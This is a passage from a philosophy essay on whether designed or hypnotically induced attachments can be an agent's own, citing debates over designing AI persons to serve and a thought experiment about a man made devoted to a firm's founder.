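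Philosophers disagree about whether it would matter that an artificial servant knew about its design and endorsed it. Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, thinks that desires can be an agent's own even if someone designed them. He imagines a machine that builds an exact duplicate of a person whom natural selection might one day produce, and he finds it hard to believe that only the natural one would be free. He thinks what matters is that the agent can reflect on its desires and reconsider them. He distinguishes designing desires from brainwashing, in which the victim already has contrary desires. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, replies that endorsement is not enough. Klara, the artificial companion in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, wholeheartedly accepts that her makers designed her to serve a child, but Schwitzgebel thinks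 she lacks self-respect because she does not see that she matters as much as the child does. He and Mara Garza had earlier argued that such agents should first have a long period in which to explore their values and perhaps reject them. Bales adds that a willing servant with no contrary desires could not in practice give up its wish to serve, so its willingness would not make it autonomous. Schwitzgebel and Bales are therefore criticising attachments that do not depend on ignorance and would easily survive disclosure.

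### The devoted man's remaining complaint

Even if the devoted man comes to admire the founder, he can object that somebody else chose what he would care about. Theories of autonomy take this objection seriously, and it differs from objecting that he was mistaken about the founder or that the founder wronged him.

If Mele is right, the man's case is worse than that of someone with an ordinary attachment because the hypnotist bypassed his judgement and left him with a devotion he could not have given up. His lack of choice can't explain the difference by itself, because he didn't choose to care about his sister or his home town either. Nor can the fact that another person chose for him, since parents often decide that their children will love music or the sea, and many of those children are grateful.

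Neither has to be true of his current admiration. He has examined the founder's record for himself and could leave the firm at any time, so if he stays, it is for reasons he has checked. If he leaves because the history sickens him, he resembles the father who kept thinking about voles, though he has much better reason to be upset.

His complaint is stronger when it is about the years before he found the invoice. He could not examine the origin of his devotion then, because he didn't know there was anything unusual about it. The two friends didn't know about the seating plan either, but each could judge the other every week by what the other said and did. His devotion had never rested on anything he could check in that way. The man who framed his invoice was in the same position until he learned the truth, even though it did not change his mind.
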